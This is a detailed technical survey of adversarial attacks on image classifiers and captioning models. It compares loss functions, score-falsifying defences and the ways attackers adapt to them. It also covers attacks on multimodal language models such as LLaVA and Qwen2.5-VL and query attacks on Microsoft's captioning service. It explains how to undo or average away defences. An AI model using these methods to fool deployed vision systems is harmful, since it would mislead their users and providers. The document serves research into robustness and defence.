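On 100 ImageNet images, the 2019 attack succeeded 70% of the time with two curved scratches, using 30,472 queries on average. With three scratches, it succeeded 73% of the time and used 21,988 queries on average. The 2022 attack did far better with fewer pixels, but it also differed in several other ways. Its differential-evolution run is the closest comparison, because the 2019 attack used the same type of optimiser.

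| | 2019, three scratches | 2022, three scratches |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Entropy | Probability margin |
| Shape parameters per scratch | Seven | Six |
| Colours | Any | Eight vivid colours |
| Average pixels changed | About 650 | At most 399 |
| Images tested | 100 | 1,000 |
| Success with differential evolution | 73% | 93.9% |

The 21-point difference can't be credited to the margin alone. The 2022 colour tests show that vivid scratches work better than dull ones, so removing the dull ones from the search may have helped. The optimiser's settings also changed. In their two-scratch run, Jere and colleagues used 500 candidates per round, so 30,472 queries allowed only 61 rounds of improvement. Giulivi and colleagues used 20 candidates and restarted the search every 200 rounds. Much of the fall in queries could come from this change.

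Running the 2022 attack with entropy in place of the margin would settle the question. The random search at the end of the previous section gives more direct evidence on losses. It did better with the margin than with cross-entropy, but wasn't tested with entropy.

### Bending the margin curve

Giulivi and colleagues also tested defences that clean up the image before the model classifies it. A median filter, which replaces each pixel's colour values with the median of its immediate neighbourhood, restored the right answer on 77.1% of the images that scratches had caused the model to misclassify, but it lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 76.7% to 73.0%. The attacker had queried only the unfiltered model, so the test doesn't measure how well the filter would work against an attacker who could query the filtered one.

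A provider can instead leave the images alone and falsify the scores. The model still makes the same mistakes on the same altered images, but the false scores mislead the attacker's search for them. If the attack then fails, the search must have depended on the scores.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Attackers*, proposed the defence that later papers usually call AAA. It divides the range of the logit margin into intervals, here 6 units long, and reverses the direction within each one. Let m be the midpoint of the interval that contains the true margin:

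reported margin = m − (true margin − m)

An attacker whose image moves steadily towards misclassification sees the following:

| True margin | Reported margin |
|---|---|
| 7.0 | 11.0 |
| 6.1 | 11.9 |
| 5.9 | 0.1 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 2.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.9 |
| −0.1 | −5.9 |

The reported margin rises as the true margin falls, except for a sudden drop where one interval meets the next. An attacker who lowers the true margin from 6.1 to 5.9 crosses such a boundary, sees a large improvement and keeps the image. Any image with a true margin between 0 and 5.9 then appears worse, so a search that keeps only improvements rejects it. The attack can succeed only by reaching a misclassification in a single step. The defence never changes the sign of the margin, so the predicted label stays the same.

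Chen and colleagues tested the defence with Square Attack, a random search that adds square blocks of colour and keeps those that lower the margin. After 2,500 queries per image, the attack had succeeded on 99.9% of correctly classified CIFAR-10 images without the defence and 15.0% with it (both calculated from the reported accuracies). On ImageNet, the figures were 88.0% and 19.0%. The attack and model were the same in each pair, so most of the original success had depended on undistorted scores.

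The defence seems to do little harm to honest users by the measures Chen and colleagues chose. Accuracy hardly changed, and processing time rose by about 14%. They also adjusted the scores to improve calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence. It fell from 3.5% to 2.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 5.4% to 4.3% on ImageNet.

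However, an average over groups can improve while individual figures get worse. A reported margin of 1 limits the top class to 73% of the probability, even if the true margin was 5 and the model gave that class more than 99%. The defence therefore has to compromise between misleading attackers and giving each user an accurate figure.

### How attackers respond

An attacker can respond to a reversed curve by searching in the opposite direction. When Chen and colleagues let Square Attack keep the images that raised the reported margin, its success within 100 queries rose from 14% to 40%, compared with 58% for the ordinary attack on an undefended model. They therefore offered a second version of the defence, which adds a sine wave to the true margin so that the reported value rises over part of each interval and falls over the rest, without sudden drops. Reversing the search raised success against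 this version only from about 17% to 19%.

That test considered an attacker who keeps to one direction. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) and *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describe attackers who alternate between directions, using essentially the same rule. The attacker lowers the reported margin until several proposals in a row bring no improvement, then raises it until progress stops again, and so on. This carries the search out of the dips in the sine wave and over the crests.

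In CIFAR-10 tests by Dashtbani and colleagues, the rule increased the attack's success rate against the sine version from 45.8% to 81.4%. Successful attacks took an average of 2,946 queries, up from 115. One reason for the increase may be that climbing out of a dip can also take the attacker back the way they came. The defence did not stop the attack, but it multiplied the number of queries needed by about 25, which still helps a provider who limits queries.

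### A dashed line

Fu and colleagues drew the lesson that any smooth stretch of the reported curve gives the attacker a direction to follow. Their Dashed Line Defense, published in February 2026, cuts the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches. With their settings, a true margin L between 0 and 6 becomes one of two values:

upper branch: 1.8 + 0.7 × L

lower branch: 1.8 − 0.3 × L

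The branch changes every 0.12 units of true margin. On the lower branch, a true margin of 5.0 becomes 0.3 and 4.0 becomes 0.6. On the upper branch, 4.9 becomes 5.23 and 3.9 becomes 4.53. An attacker who looks for low values gets stuck on the lower branch, where reducing the true margin raises the reported one. An attacker who looks for high values instead moves to the upper branch, where high values lead back to where the search started.

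Fu and colleagues tested four search rules based on Square Attack on 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. Each pixel could change by up to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1, about three times the limit in the previous section's ImageNet tests. The table shows the success rates against one of their three models after 2,500 queries.

| Search rule | No defence | AAA, reversed | AAA, sine | Dashed line |
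|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only improvements | 98.4% | 26.6% | 47.6% | 27.7% |
| Change direction when stuck | 94.1% | 77.8% | 63.2% | 28.1% |
| Sometimes accept a worse image | 63.6% | 29.2% | 44.2% | 35.2% |
| Accept worse images less and less often | 41.9% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.1% |

An attacker who can choose among the rules succeeds on 98.4% of images when there is no defence, on 77.8% or 63.2% against the two forms of AAA, and on 39.1% against the dashed line. On the other two models, the best rule against the dashed line succeeds on 33.7% and 18.6% of images.

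The rule in the bottom row, simulated annealing, accepts some worse images at random, so it follows the scores less closely than the others. It did nearly as well with false scores as with true ones. A poorly guided search could therefore succeed on about four images in ten, and accurate scores accounted for most of the rest.

Fu and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the ordinary search's chance of success against a version of the defence that picks the branch at random. The chance is at most 1 in 2,048, even with unlimited queries, if the image starts with a margin of at least 6, each step changes the margin by less than 0.5, and the two branches are equally likely. The ordinary search succeeded on 29.8% of images against this version. Many images must have started with smaller margins, or Square Attack must have taken larger steps, so the theorem has little bearing on this attack.

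A more serious weakness is that an attacker who knew the interval length and the slope could undo the distortion completely and run an ordinary attack. In the interval from 0 to 6, for example, the lower branch gives only values up to 1.8 and the upper branch only values above it. A reported margin of 0.3 must therefore come from the lower branch, and solving 1.8 − 0.3 × L = 0.3 gives the true margin of 5.0. The same calculation works in every interval. The four search rules in the table don't use this knowledge. A patient attacker who didn't know the two constants might be able to estimate them by blending one image gradually into another and plotting the reported margins.

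The defence never changes the predicted label and adds negligible computation, but it can make the confidence figures very misleading. If only two classes have appreciable probability, a true margin of 5.0 means a confidence of 99.3%, which the defence changes to 57%. For a nearly identical photograph with a true margin of 4.9, it would report 99.5%. A hospital or factory that sends uncertain cases to a person could not rely on such figures.

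### Random scales

Random Logit Scaling, which Dashtbani and colleagues published in July 2026, is simpler. For every query, the service multiplies all the logits by a random positive number. The top class stays the same, but the probability margin can rise or fall sharply. For the plane, with logits of 4, 3 and 0, a factor of 0.5 gives a probability margin of 0.23 and a factor of 5 gives 0.99. A scratch that helps the attack can seem to hurt it if its query draws a larger factor.

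Dashtbani and colleagues allowed 10,000 queries per image and the same pixel limit as Fu and colleagues. Without the defence, Square Attack succeeded on every ImageNet image. With it, the attack succeeded on 59.6% when the factor lay between 0.5 and 10, and on 48.5% when it lay between 0.5 and 1,000. Dashtbani and colleagues also tried an attack that recolours a limited number of pixels, which is closer to the scratches. With 300 pixels on ImageNet, its success rate fell from 100% to 73.4% with the narrower range and 60.8% with the wider one. The defence seems to protect less well against large changes to a few pixels, perhaps because these more often succeed by chance.

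The standard way to counter randomness in the scores is to send the same image many times and average the results. On CIFAR-10, averaging over 100 repeats per image raised Square Attack's success rate from 36–40% to 72–74%, depending on the range of factors.

Averaging may not be necessary. The random factor does not change the difference-of-logits ratio from the previous section, so an attacker who can read all the scores could minimise this ratio instead of the margin. If the service returns probabilities, the attacker can take logs to recover the gaps between logits. This would fail if the factor were so large that the smaller probabilities rounded to zero, which is likely with factors in the hundreds. The narrower range gives less protection of this kind.

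With the wider range, honest users get the right label as often as before but learn almost nothing from the confidence scores. About 99% of the factors between 0.5 and 1,000 are larger than 10, and factors of that size push the confidence for most images close to 100%. On a CIFAR-10 model that is wrong 4.47% of the time, the wider range raised the calibration error from 2.68% to 4.48%, almost exactly what it would be if the model always reported complete certainty. The narrower range raised it to 4.01% on average. Square Attack still succeeded on 43.1% of CIFAR-10 images against the wider range, again suggesting that a large minority of images can be attacked with little guidance from the scores.

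### Misleading gradients

In October 2026, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues introduced a third design, the Gradient Confusion Defense, in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. It is deterministic, so attackers can't remove it by averaging, and it accounts for how the model responds to each pixel.

For every query, the service uses its access to the model to compute the gradient of the true margin. It then searches for altered probabilities that would make this gradient appear to point the opposite way. A limit on the total change keeps the altered probabilities close to the originals. Finding them exactly is too hard, so the method uses an approximation and a numerical optimiser. On ImageNet, it directly adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores. If the changes would alter the predicted label, the service corrects them.

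Javeri and colleagues compared several defences against attacks limited to 1,000 queries per image. The success rates in the table are for one CIFAR-10 model. The last column gives the average total change to the probabilities, measured separately on 1,000 ImageNet images.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Few-pixel attack | Average change to scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 79.8% | 0 |
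| AAA, sine | 43.4% | 32.1% | 66.8% | 0.28 |
| Random Logit Scaling (0.5 to 10) | 47.3% | 21.1% | 51.8% | 0.33 |
| Gradient Confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 38.6% | 0.58 |

SignHunter, in the third column, guesses whether each part of the image should get brighter or darker and checks each guess against the scores. Gradient Confusion gave the best protection against all three attacks, but it also changed the scores the most. An average change of 0.58 means that the defence moved 29% of the probability from some classes to others. The change exceeds the limit of 0.5 that Javeri and colleagues set, presumably because the service rescales the scores after optimisation. A fair comparison would give all the defences the same amount of distortion. Gradient Confusion also adds about 15% to the time per query but leaves accuracy unchanged.

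The measured angles between the true and apparent gradients were smaller than the design suggests, averaging 25 to 28 degrees over 100 steps of Square Attack on ten CIFAR-10 images. At such angles, a small step along the apparent gradient still lowers the true margin. Javeri and colleagues prove that the share of small random steps the attacker misjudges is at least the angle divided by 180 degrees, or about 15% here. Errors at that rate would slow a search but hardly explain a drop in success from 99.4% to 30.7%. Dead ends in the reported margin, like those in the earlier defences, may account for some of the difference.

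Gradient Confusion's results against adaptive attackers are also a little weaker than Javeri and colleagues present them. On an ImageNet model, averaging succeeded on 24.0% of images and changing direction on 30.1%, which they treat as the worst case. But plain Square Attack succeeded on 33.8% in their main test of the same model. That is still lower than the 40.5% that changing direction achieved against AAA, and slightly lower than the 36.2% that averaging achieved against Random Logit Scaling. None of these attacks was designed specifically for Gradient Confusion, and AAA looked strong until someone designed an attack for it.

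### Attacks that use only the label

The four defences always or nearly always preserve the predicted label, so the same images still fool the model. Label-only attacks, such as Cheng and colleagues' search for the shortest distance to a label change, therefore work just as they would against an undefended model. The papers on AAA, the dashed line and random scaling all acknowledge this.

Chen and colleagues consider the gap acceptable because label-only attacks typically need thousands of queries, while score-based ones can succeed with dozens. At most, then, a provider that falsifies scores forces attackers to use the slower label-only methods, which helps where queries are expensive or closely monitored. A provider whose users don't need confidence scores could get the same protection by returning only the label, without the risk that an attacker will learn to undo the distortion.

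## Attacks with full access to a captioning model

An attacker with full access to a captioning model can use a margin loss, even though the model has no list of captions to score. The attacker reads the word scores at each position in the sentence, computes a margin for each word and adds up the results. Chen and colleagues did this in 2017 with an attack called Show-and-Fool. (They are not the Chen and colleagues who later designed the AAA defence.) Outsiders can't use a margin loss against a commercial captioning service because the service doesn't return the word scores.

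### A margin for each word

The attacker first chooses a target caption. At each position, the attacker feeds the model the target caption's own earlier words, whatever the model would have written by itself, and reads the logits for the next word. Researchers call this teacher forcing. Show-and-Fool then minimises

loss = sum over positions of max(best other word's logit − target word's logit, −ε)

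This is Carlini and Wagner's loss for classifiers, applied once per word. Each term is positive while another word scores higher than the target word, and negative once the target word scores highest. The constant ε, like the earlier κ, sets the lead beyond which the loss stops falling. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 in their main tests. As in Carlini and Wagner's attack, a constant c balances the loss against the size of the change to the image.

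Suppose a photograph shows birds and the attacker wants the caption "dogs chase cats". The attacker tries two further changes to a partly altered image. The three middle columns give the highest logit among the other words minus the target word's logit, before the cut-off is applied.

| Image | "dogs" | "chase" | "cats" | Sum without cut-off | Sum with cut-off at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | −2.0 | 0.4 | −3.5 | −5.1 | −1.6 |
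| Change A | −2.0 | 0.4 | −5.0 | −6.6 | −1.6 |
| Change B | −1.2 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −3.0 | −2.3 |

Only change B makes all three target words lead. Without the cut-off, A seems best and B seems worse than the current image, because the large lead of "cats" outweighs the failure of "chase" to lead. With the cut-off, B is best and A is no improvement on the current image. The attack then keeps working on "chase" until it also leads by 1.

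*Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes the same problem in speech recognition. If the target is "ABCD" and the system already outputs "ABCX", a loss without a cut-off still rewards making the "A" more like an "A", although only the last letter needs to change.

Even with the cut-off, the total can be negative when the caption is wrong. For example, nine words that each lead by 1 and a tenth that trails by 5 add up to −4. To confirm success, the attacker therefore has to generate the caption and compare it with the target. The stop word also has to lead, or the caption will continue past the target sentence. Chen and colleagues' printed formula leaves out the stop word, though their alternative loss, based on log probability, includes it.

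### Greedy decoding and beam search

If every target word has the highest logit at its position, a model that always picks the top word must produce the target caption. It picks the first target word and feeds it back in. The attacker measured the second word's logit with this same input, so the model picks the second target word too, and so on to the stop word.

This argument fails for beam search, which ranks partial sentences by their total probability. After change B, "dogs" might have a probability of 0.60, "chase" 0.27 and "cats" 0.45, which is consistent with the leads in the table. The caption "dogs chase cats" then has a total probability of about 0.07. The next most likely first word, "birds", has a probability of 0.18. But if "eat" and "bread" each follow with a probability of 0.9, "birds eat bread" has a total probability of about 0.15, and a beam search that keeps two partial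 sentences will return it.

The usual alternative to the margin loss is the negative log probability of the target caption, which is the sum of the cross-entropies of its words. Minimising this loss can guarantee that beam search returns the target. Once the target has more than half of the total probability, no other sentence can be more probable. Every prefix of the target also has more than half, so a beam search that ranks candidates by total probability never drops it.

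Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of the DeepSpeech system with two objectives, using ten target phrases for each of 100 recordings. Their first attack used the log probability of the phrase. It succeeded every time, with added noise averaging 31 decibels below the original sound. Starting from those results, they switched to a margin for each character, which lowered the noise to 38 decibels below the original. However, the recordings with quieter noise were only certain to work against greedy decoding. With beam search, the transcript often moved closer to the target phrase without matching it.

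*Houdini* (2017) had proposed a more general objective for structured outputs, such as speech transcripts and captions, whose parts depend on one another. It combines a term based on the model's scores with the task's own measure of error, such as the number of wrong words in a transcript. According to Carlini and Wagner, the attack could only reach target phrases that sounded like the original.

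### Keywords in any position

Show-and-Fool has a second version for an attacker who only wants certain words to appear in the caption. For each keyword, the attack computes the clipped term at every position and keeps the lowest value, so the keyword can appear wherever it is easiest to place. It then sums these values over all keywords.

The attacker now has no target sentence to feed the model, so Chen and colleagues start with the caption of the unaltered photograph and replace it every five steps with the caption the model generates for the altered image. The keywords gradually appear in the caption.

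Two or more keywords can compete for the same position in the caption. Suppose that after "a" the logits are 6.0 for "dog" and 5.9 for "cat", and that both keywords do best at this position. Their terms are −0.1 and 0.1, so the loss is zero and both seem close to success, but only one word can fill the position. Chen and colleagues therefore add a gate that sets a keyword's term to a very large constant at any position where another keyword has the top score. The attack then has to find another position for "cat". In one of their examples, with the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee", a photograph of a cake received the caption "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee".

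### Results on 1,000 photographs

Chen and colleagues tested both versions on 1,000 photographs from COCO, a standard captioning dataset, using a public copy of Google's Show and Tell model. Each target was the caption the model had given another photograph, and the output had to match it word for word. For the keyword tests, they took one to three nouns, verbs, adjectives or adverbs from such a caption. They searched for a suitable constant c separately for each image.

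| Target | Success with margin | Average L2 change | Success with log probability | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact caption | 95.8% | 2.21 | 95.4% | 1.86 |
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 | 99.2% | 1.31 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 | 96.9% | 2.02 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 | 95.7% | 2.12 |

An L2 change of 2.21 is tiny for an image of this size. Spread evenly, it would move each colour value by about half a step on the usual 256-level scale. When the attack failed to produce all three keywords, the caption typically still contained one or two of them.

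For exact captions, the two losses differ by four images in 1,000. Chen and colleagues attribute this small difference to the lack of any defence on the model, and recommend the logit margin for general use because softmax gradients can vanish. Their derivation concerns the gradient of a word's probability, which is close to zero for very improbable words. But the loss uses the log of that probability, which pushes up the target word's logit with a weight of 1 − p, where p is the word's probability. This weight is 0.95 when p is 0.05 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. Log probability therefore puts most of its weight on words the attack has not yet achieved, much as the margin does with its cut-off.

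The stalling described earlier for cross-entropy arises when an untargeted attack tries to lower a probability that is already near 1. A targeted attack largely avoids this problem, apart from rounding errors, because the target word's probability usually starts near 0. This makes the tie between the two losses less surprising. The tie suggests that the choice between them matters little for an attacker who can read the word scores, which both losses require.

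Log probability needed changes 14% to 19% smaller than the logit margin did, whereas Carlini and Wagner had found that the logit margin needed smaller changes than cross-entropy on classifiers. One possible reason is that ε was 1, which makes the attack aim for a lead of a full logit at every position, although any lead is enough for greedy decoding. A run with ε at zero would test this.

### Attacking the image encoder alone

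Show and Tell uses an image classifier, without its final layer, to turn the photograph into numbers for the sentence generator. Chen and colleagues tested whether an ordinary attack on that classifier would be enough to control the caption. They took 800 ImageNet photographs, gave each a random target class, and ran Carlini and Wagner's attack and an early relative of PGD. Both attacks fooled the classifier every time, but the captions matched the target class in only 22.4% and 34.5% of cases respectively, even with larger changes to the images.

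These figures aren't directly comparable with 95.8%, because the photographs were different and the criterion was much looser. A caption counted as a success if it contained any word from the name of the target class or from up to five levels of broader categories, so "food" counted when the target was broccoli. A stricter criterion could only have lowered the two rates.

The weak point seems to be the class label, though, rather than the decision to attack the encoder. Many sets of internal numbers lead to the label "broccoli", but most of them may not lead the sentence generator to describe broccoli. *Mimic and Fool* (Chaturvedi and Garain, 2019) instead started from a blank image and changed it until the encoder's output matched its output for a real photograph. The captions for the two images were then identical in 74.0% of cases on Show and Tell and 81.0% on a successor, Show, Attend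 and Tell. This attack doesn't limit the size of the change, and its images look like noise, so the results show how much the encoder's output determines the caption, not how easily a small change can control it. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026) reports that, with a limit on the change, matching a target image's features gave the intended description for between 2% and 47% of image pairs across four recent models.

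### Captions with blanks

An attacker may specify only a few words at fixed positions in a caption and leave the rest open, as in "a ___ cat". In *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019), Xu, Wu and colleagues treated the open words as hidden variables, unknowns that affect the outcome but that the attacker doesn't fix. They tried two objectives.

The likelihood objective adds up the probabilities of all the captions that fit the pattern. Suppose the pattern is "a _ cat" and the first word is certain to be "a". The next word is "black" with probability 0.4, "small" with 0.3 or "dog" with 0.2. If "cat" then follows with probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.01 respectively, the three fillings contribute 0.20 + 0.12 + 0.002, or about 0.32. With several blanks and a full vocabulary, there are far too many fillings to add up, so Xu and colleagues keep only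 the three most probable words for each blank. They alternate between estimating how likely each filling is and changing the image to make the likely ones more probable.

Xu and colleagues' margin objective compares whole sentences. It is the log probability of the best caption that fits the pattern minus that of the best rival. They point out that Show-and-Fool scores every rival word as a continuation of the target's earlier words, so it never scores a rival sentence such as "birds eat bread". Their objective scores each rival word as a continuation of the rival's own earlier words, which should help against beam search. But they build the rival one word at a time, taking the best word at each step. In the earlier example, this procedure would start with "dogs", even with the bonus of 1 they add for each wrong word, so it would also miss "birds eat bread".

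They ran both objectives on 1,000 COCO photographs with five targets each. Against Show, Attend and Tell, the success rates were:

| Open words | Likelihood | Whole-caption margin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| One | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Two | 75.9% | 84.7% |
| Three | 56.0% | 75.3% |

Success falls as the attacker specifies fewer words, which is surprising because any image that produces a complete caption also satisfies the patterns Xu and colleagues made by deleting words from it. An attacker who wanted "a ___ cat" would have succeeded more often by filling in the blank with a word the model might plausibly use. Blanks make the search harder because the word in each one changes the probabilities of all the words after it. The margin objective may handle blanks better because it works with one way of filling them at a time.

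Xu and colleagues also ran Show-and-Fool on 5,000 complete captions, using a single trained copy of Show and Tell for all the methods:

| Objective | Success | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability (their likelihood objective with no blanks) | 71.3% | 2.35 |
| Word-by-word logit margin | 65.9% | 1.74 |
| Sum of the target words' logits | 52.3% | 1.52 |
| Whole-caption margin | 50.0% | 4.79 |

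The sum of logits in the third row ignores the rival words, so it can improve while their logits rise just as fast. Subtracting the highest rival logit added nearly 14 points. Log probability scored about 5 points higher than the margin, but its changes to the image were a third larger, so this test doesn't clearly show which of the two is better either.

The margin's success rate is 30 points lower than in the original study. Xu and colleagues used the same trade-off between success and the size of the change for every image, whereas Chen and colleagues tuned it for each image. On Show, Attend and Tell, penalising the size of the change 100 times more heavily cut the likelihood attack's success from 99.3% to 41.3%. Xu and colleagues also set the cut-off constant to 10,000, which in effect removes the cut-off. The original study's 95.8% is therefore a result for a carefully tuned attack.

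The design of the captioning model also affects how well an attack works. Show and Tell receives the image only once, before the first word, and Xu and colleagues found that words later in the caption were harder to control. Show, Attend and Tell uses the image again at every word. This may explain why the likelihood attack reached 99.3% on Show, Attend and Tell but only 44.0% on the copy of Show and Tell that Xu and colleagues trained.

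The target captions behind all these success rates came from the model's own output, so they were captions it might plausibly have written. When Xu and colleagues tried a few passive sentences, only one of three models could be made to produce them, and none produced a sentence with a relative clause. They also tried an untargeted attack that lowers the probability of the original caption. The two results they show are ungrammatical. They saw no point in counting successes for this attack, because many meaningless word strings lie close to every meaningful caption.

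### Newer captioning models

Recent attacks on captions mostly use log probability. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, ran 10,000 steps of Auto-PGD with this loss against LLaVA-1.5 on 25 photographs, with three target captions each. With the model's standard image encoder, success was close to 100%, even when no pixel could change by more than 4/255. When they rebuilt the model with an encoder already trained on attacked web images and their captions, the attack mostly failed. The rebuilt model described ordinary COCO photographs almost as well as the original, scoring 120.3 against 121.3 on CIDEr, a measure of agreement with human captions.

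A low loss doesn't always mean that the caption has changed. In *Corrupted but Correct*, Arokiaraj, Huang and colleagues (2026) attacked Qwen2.5-VL with "A coconut." as the target. They describe images on which the teacher-forced loss fell almost to zero while the model still wrote its original description. Averaging the loss over words can hide such a failure, because an average of 0.5 over three tokens can mean that two are certain and the other has a probability of only 22%. Their own explanation is harder to accept. They report that "coconut" ranked exactly 3,488th among the possible next tokens for all 200 images, attacked or not. A rank that stays the same when the image changes suggests a fault in the measurement, especially as the model did write the word for 38 of the attacked images.

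*CaptionFool* (Parekh, March 2026) looks for one pattern that works on any photograph. It attacks BLIP, a transformer-based captioning model that divides an image into small square patches. The objective is cross-entropy on a target sentence of the form "a picture of a ...", plus a small term that acts on how much attention the model pays to the altered patches. Parekh chose the patches that most often received high attention across a batch of Flickr photographs, then optimised their contents for the whole batch at once.

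On 50 COCO photographs not used in the optimisation, a pattern covering 7 of 577 patches made BLIP, a captioning model from 2022, produce the target word 94% to 96% of the time on average, depending on the type of word. The averages were 78% to 89% with five patches and 46% to 61% with three. No other model was tested.

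## Microsoft's captioning service: minimising the confidence of a caption

Microsoft's captioning service returned a caption and a confidence score for each image, but not the scores of the individual words. Two overlapping groups of researchers, Jere and colleagues in 2019 and Giulivi and colleagues in 2021, attacked the service using only this output. They searched for scratches on the image that made the confidence score as low as possible.

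### Two attacks on photographs of planes

The 2019 attack started from a photograph that the service captioned "a large passenger jet flying through a cloudy blue sky", with a confidence of 0.87. An evolutionary search drew three scratches on it, trying 50 candidates in each of up to 50 rounds, for at most 2,500 queries. The confidence fell to 0.25, and the service returned several wrong captions, including "a group of people flying kites in the sky", and in one case no caption. All the altered images that Jere and colleagues show are versions of this photograph.

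Giulivi and colleagues attacked the service on 6 September 2021, also with a single photograph, which it captioned "a plane flying in the sky". They allowed three scratches of up to 500 pixels each, anywhere in the image, though the scratches they show changed far fewer than 1,500 pixels in total. The caption first changed in small ways, for example from "A plane" to "A jet", and then changed significantly within six iterations. Each iteration in their published algorithm is one query, so the service probably gave a wrong caption after about six scratched images. A round in the 2019 search took 50 queries. They describe the results as qualitative and give no success rate. Both groups reported the weakness to Microsoft.

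The objective in both tests was the confidence itself:

loss = h(x)

where h(x) is the figure that the service returns for image x. Giulivi and colleagues reasoned that pushing the confidence down would lead the model to write wrong captions. Jere and colleagues had relied on a similar idea when they maximised entropy on ImageNet.

The 2019 and 2021 attacks probably reached different models. In October 2020, Microsoft announced a new captioning model for Azure, its cloud platform, and compared it with the one its products had used since 2015. A customer asked whether existing connections to the service would get the improvement. boxinli, the Microsoft employee who wrote *Apps can now narrate what they see in the world* (2020), replied that requests should go to version 3.1 of the interface. If the 2021 attack sent requests to an older version, it might still have reached the old model.

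### Why the caption has no margin

By default the service returned a single caption, so Giulivi and colleagues had no second score to subtract. According to Microsoft's *Describe Image*, the reference page for version 3.1, customers could request more captions by raising a setting called maxCandidates from its default of 1. Microsoft's *Computer Vision API (v3.2)* describes the same option and includes a sample response from a model dated April 2021. An attacker in September 2021 could therefore probably have obtained scores for several captions of the same image.

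Those scores would not have provided a usable margin, as two of Microsoft's examples show. The captions of a city come from an employee's reply to *How to get 3 text from Computer vision REST API ?* (keroido, 2020), a question on the company's forum. The captions of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, come from the version 3.1 reference page.

| Example | Caption | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
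| City | a large city | 0.955 |
| | an old photo of a large city | 0.933 |
| | an old photo of a city | 0.932 |
| Nadella | Satya Nadella sitting on a bench | 0.483 |
| | Satya Nadella is sitting on a bench | 0.400 |
| | Satya Nadella sitting in front of a building | 0.380 |

The top two captions of Nadella differ only by the word "is". The first scores 0.083 higher, and this difference measures how much the service favours one wording over the other. If the attacker drove it below zero, the service would put "is sitting" first, and the caption would be just as accurate as before. The third caption has a different meaning, but it may also be true, since a man can sit on a bench in front of a building.

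A classifier avoids this problem because each test image has one correct label and every other class counts as wrong. An attacker could try to do something similar for captions by sorting the candidates into true and false and subtracting the best false score from the best true score. For an unaltered photograph, however, all the returned candidates may be true, so the attacker would have no false score to subtract and would have to search without a margin until a false caption entered the list. A person or program would also have to judge every candidate after every query.

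The scores of the three city captions in the table add up to 2.82 and those of the three Nadella captions to 1.26, so the scores also can't be probabilities divided among the possible captions. With a softmax, any probability that the right class loses must go to other classes, so an attacker who lowers it far enough is sure to cause a mistake. Lowering a caption's score doesn't guarantee a mistake, because the scores of all the captions can fall together. If "a plane flying in the sky" scores 0.25 on an image, every other caption may score less.

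### How Microsoft computed the confidence

*Rich Image Captioning in the Wild* (Tran, He and colleagues, 2016) describes a captioning system that Microsoft built and made publicly available. Jere and colleagues may well have attacked this system, since Microsoft was still using its older captioning model in 2019, but neither paper confirms this.

The system produced a caption in stages. A vision network detected objects and other visual concepts in the image. A language model used them to write candidate captions, and another pair of networks turned the image and each caption into lists of 1,000 numbers and measured how well they matched. This match was the main signal for choosing a caption. A separate model then estimated the confidence of the chosen caption by logistic regression, which passes a weighted sum s through an S-shaped curve:

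confidence = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

The sum had 2,005 inputs: the 1,000 numbers for the image, the 1,000 for the caption, the match between them, two versions of the language model's score, the caption's length, and the logarithm of the number of detected concepts the caption mentioned. Tran and colleagues set the weights using about 2,450 image-caption pairs that people had rated "excellent", "good", "bad" or "embarrassing".

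The confidence score was therefore a prediction of how people would rate the caption, which gives the attack a better rationale than Giulivi and colleagues offer. On 1,380 photographs from Instagram, the average confidence was 0.59 for captions that people rated excellent, 0.51 for good ones, 0.26 for bad ones and 0.20 for embarrassing ones, with standard deviations all close to 0.2. If the scores in each group roughly follow a bell curve, about nine in ten captions with a confidence below 0.25 were bad or embarrassing, compared with 68% of all captions.

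However, that relationship holds across different photographs, whereas the attacker compares many altered versions of one photograph. About half of the inputs to the confidence model describe the image alone. Scratches can change those inputs, and so lower the confidence, while the caption stays the same. The model also had nearly as many weights as training examples, so some of the weights may reflect chance patterns in the training set. A search that tries 2,500 images could find scratches that lower the confidence because of those patterns, without making the caption worse.

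When the confidence is close to 1, the S-shaped curve is nearly flat, and a useful change to the image may lower the confidence by only a tiny amount. This is not itself an obstacle, because Microsoft returned the confidence to about 16 decimal places, and many gradient-free searches only compare two images to find which scored lower. For such a search, minimising the confidence is the same as minimising s.

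It is less clear how the newer model's confidence works. In its transparency note for the service, Microsoft says that a confidence score represents the accuracy of a prediction as a percentage, but doesn't explain how the service produces the score for a caption.

### When the service withheld a caption

When a caption's confidence fell below 0.25, the 2016 system replaced the caption with a template such as "this image is about" followed by the most prominent concept. On the Instagram photographs, this raised the share of captions that people rated excellent or good from 31.5% to 47.9%.

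The lowest confidence in the 2019 attack was also 0.25. This may be a coincidence, but it would also fit if the service was still replacing or withholding captions below that level. An empty response was possible by October 2020, because the sample code that boxinli published prints "No description detected" when the list of captions is empty. The reference pages for versions 3.1 and 3.2 don't state when this happens.

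One of Jere and colleagues' aims was to make the service return no caption, and confidence minimisation suits that aim well if the service withholds captions with low scores. However, a missing caption has no confidence score, so the attacker has to choose a value for it. If the attacker chooses zero, the search will rank an empty response above every wrong caption.

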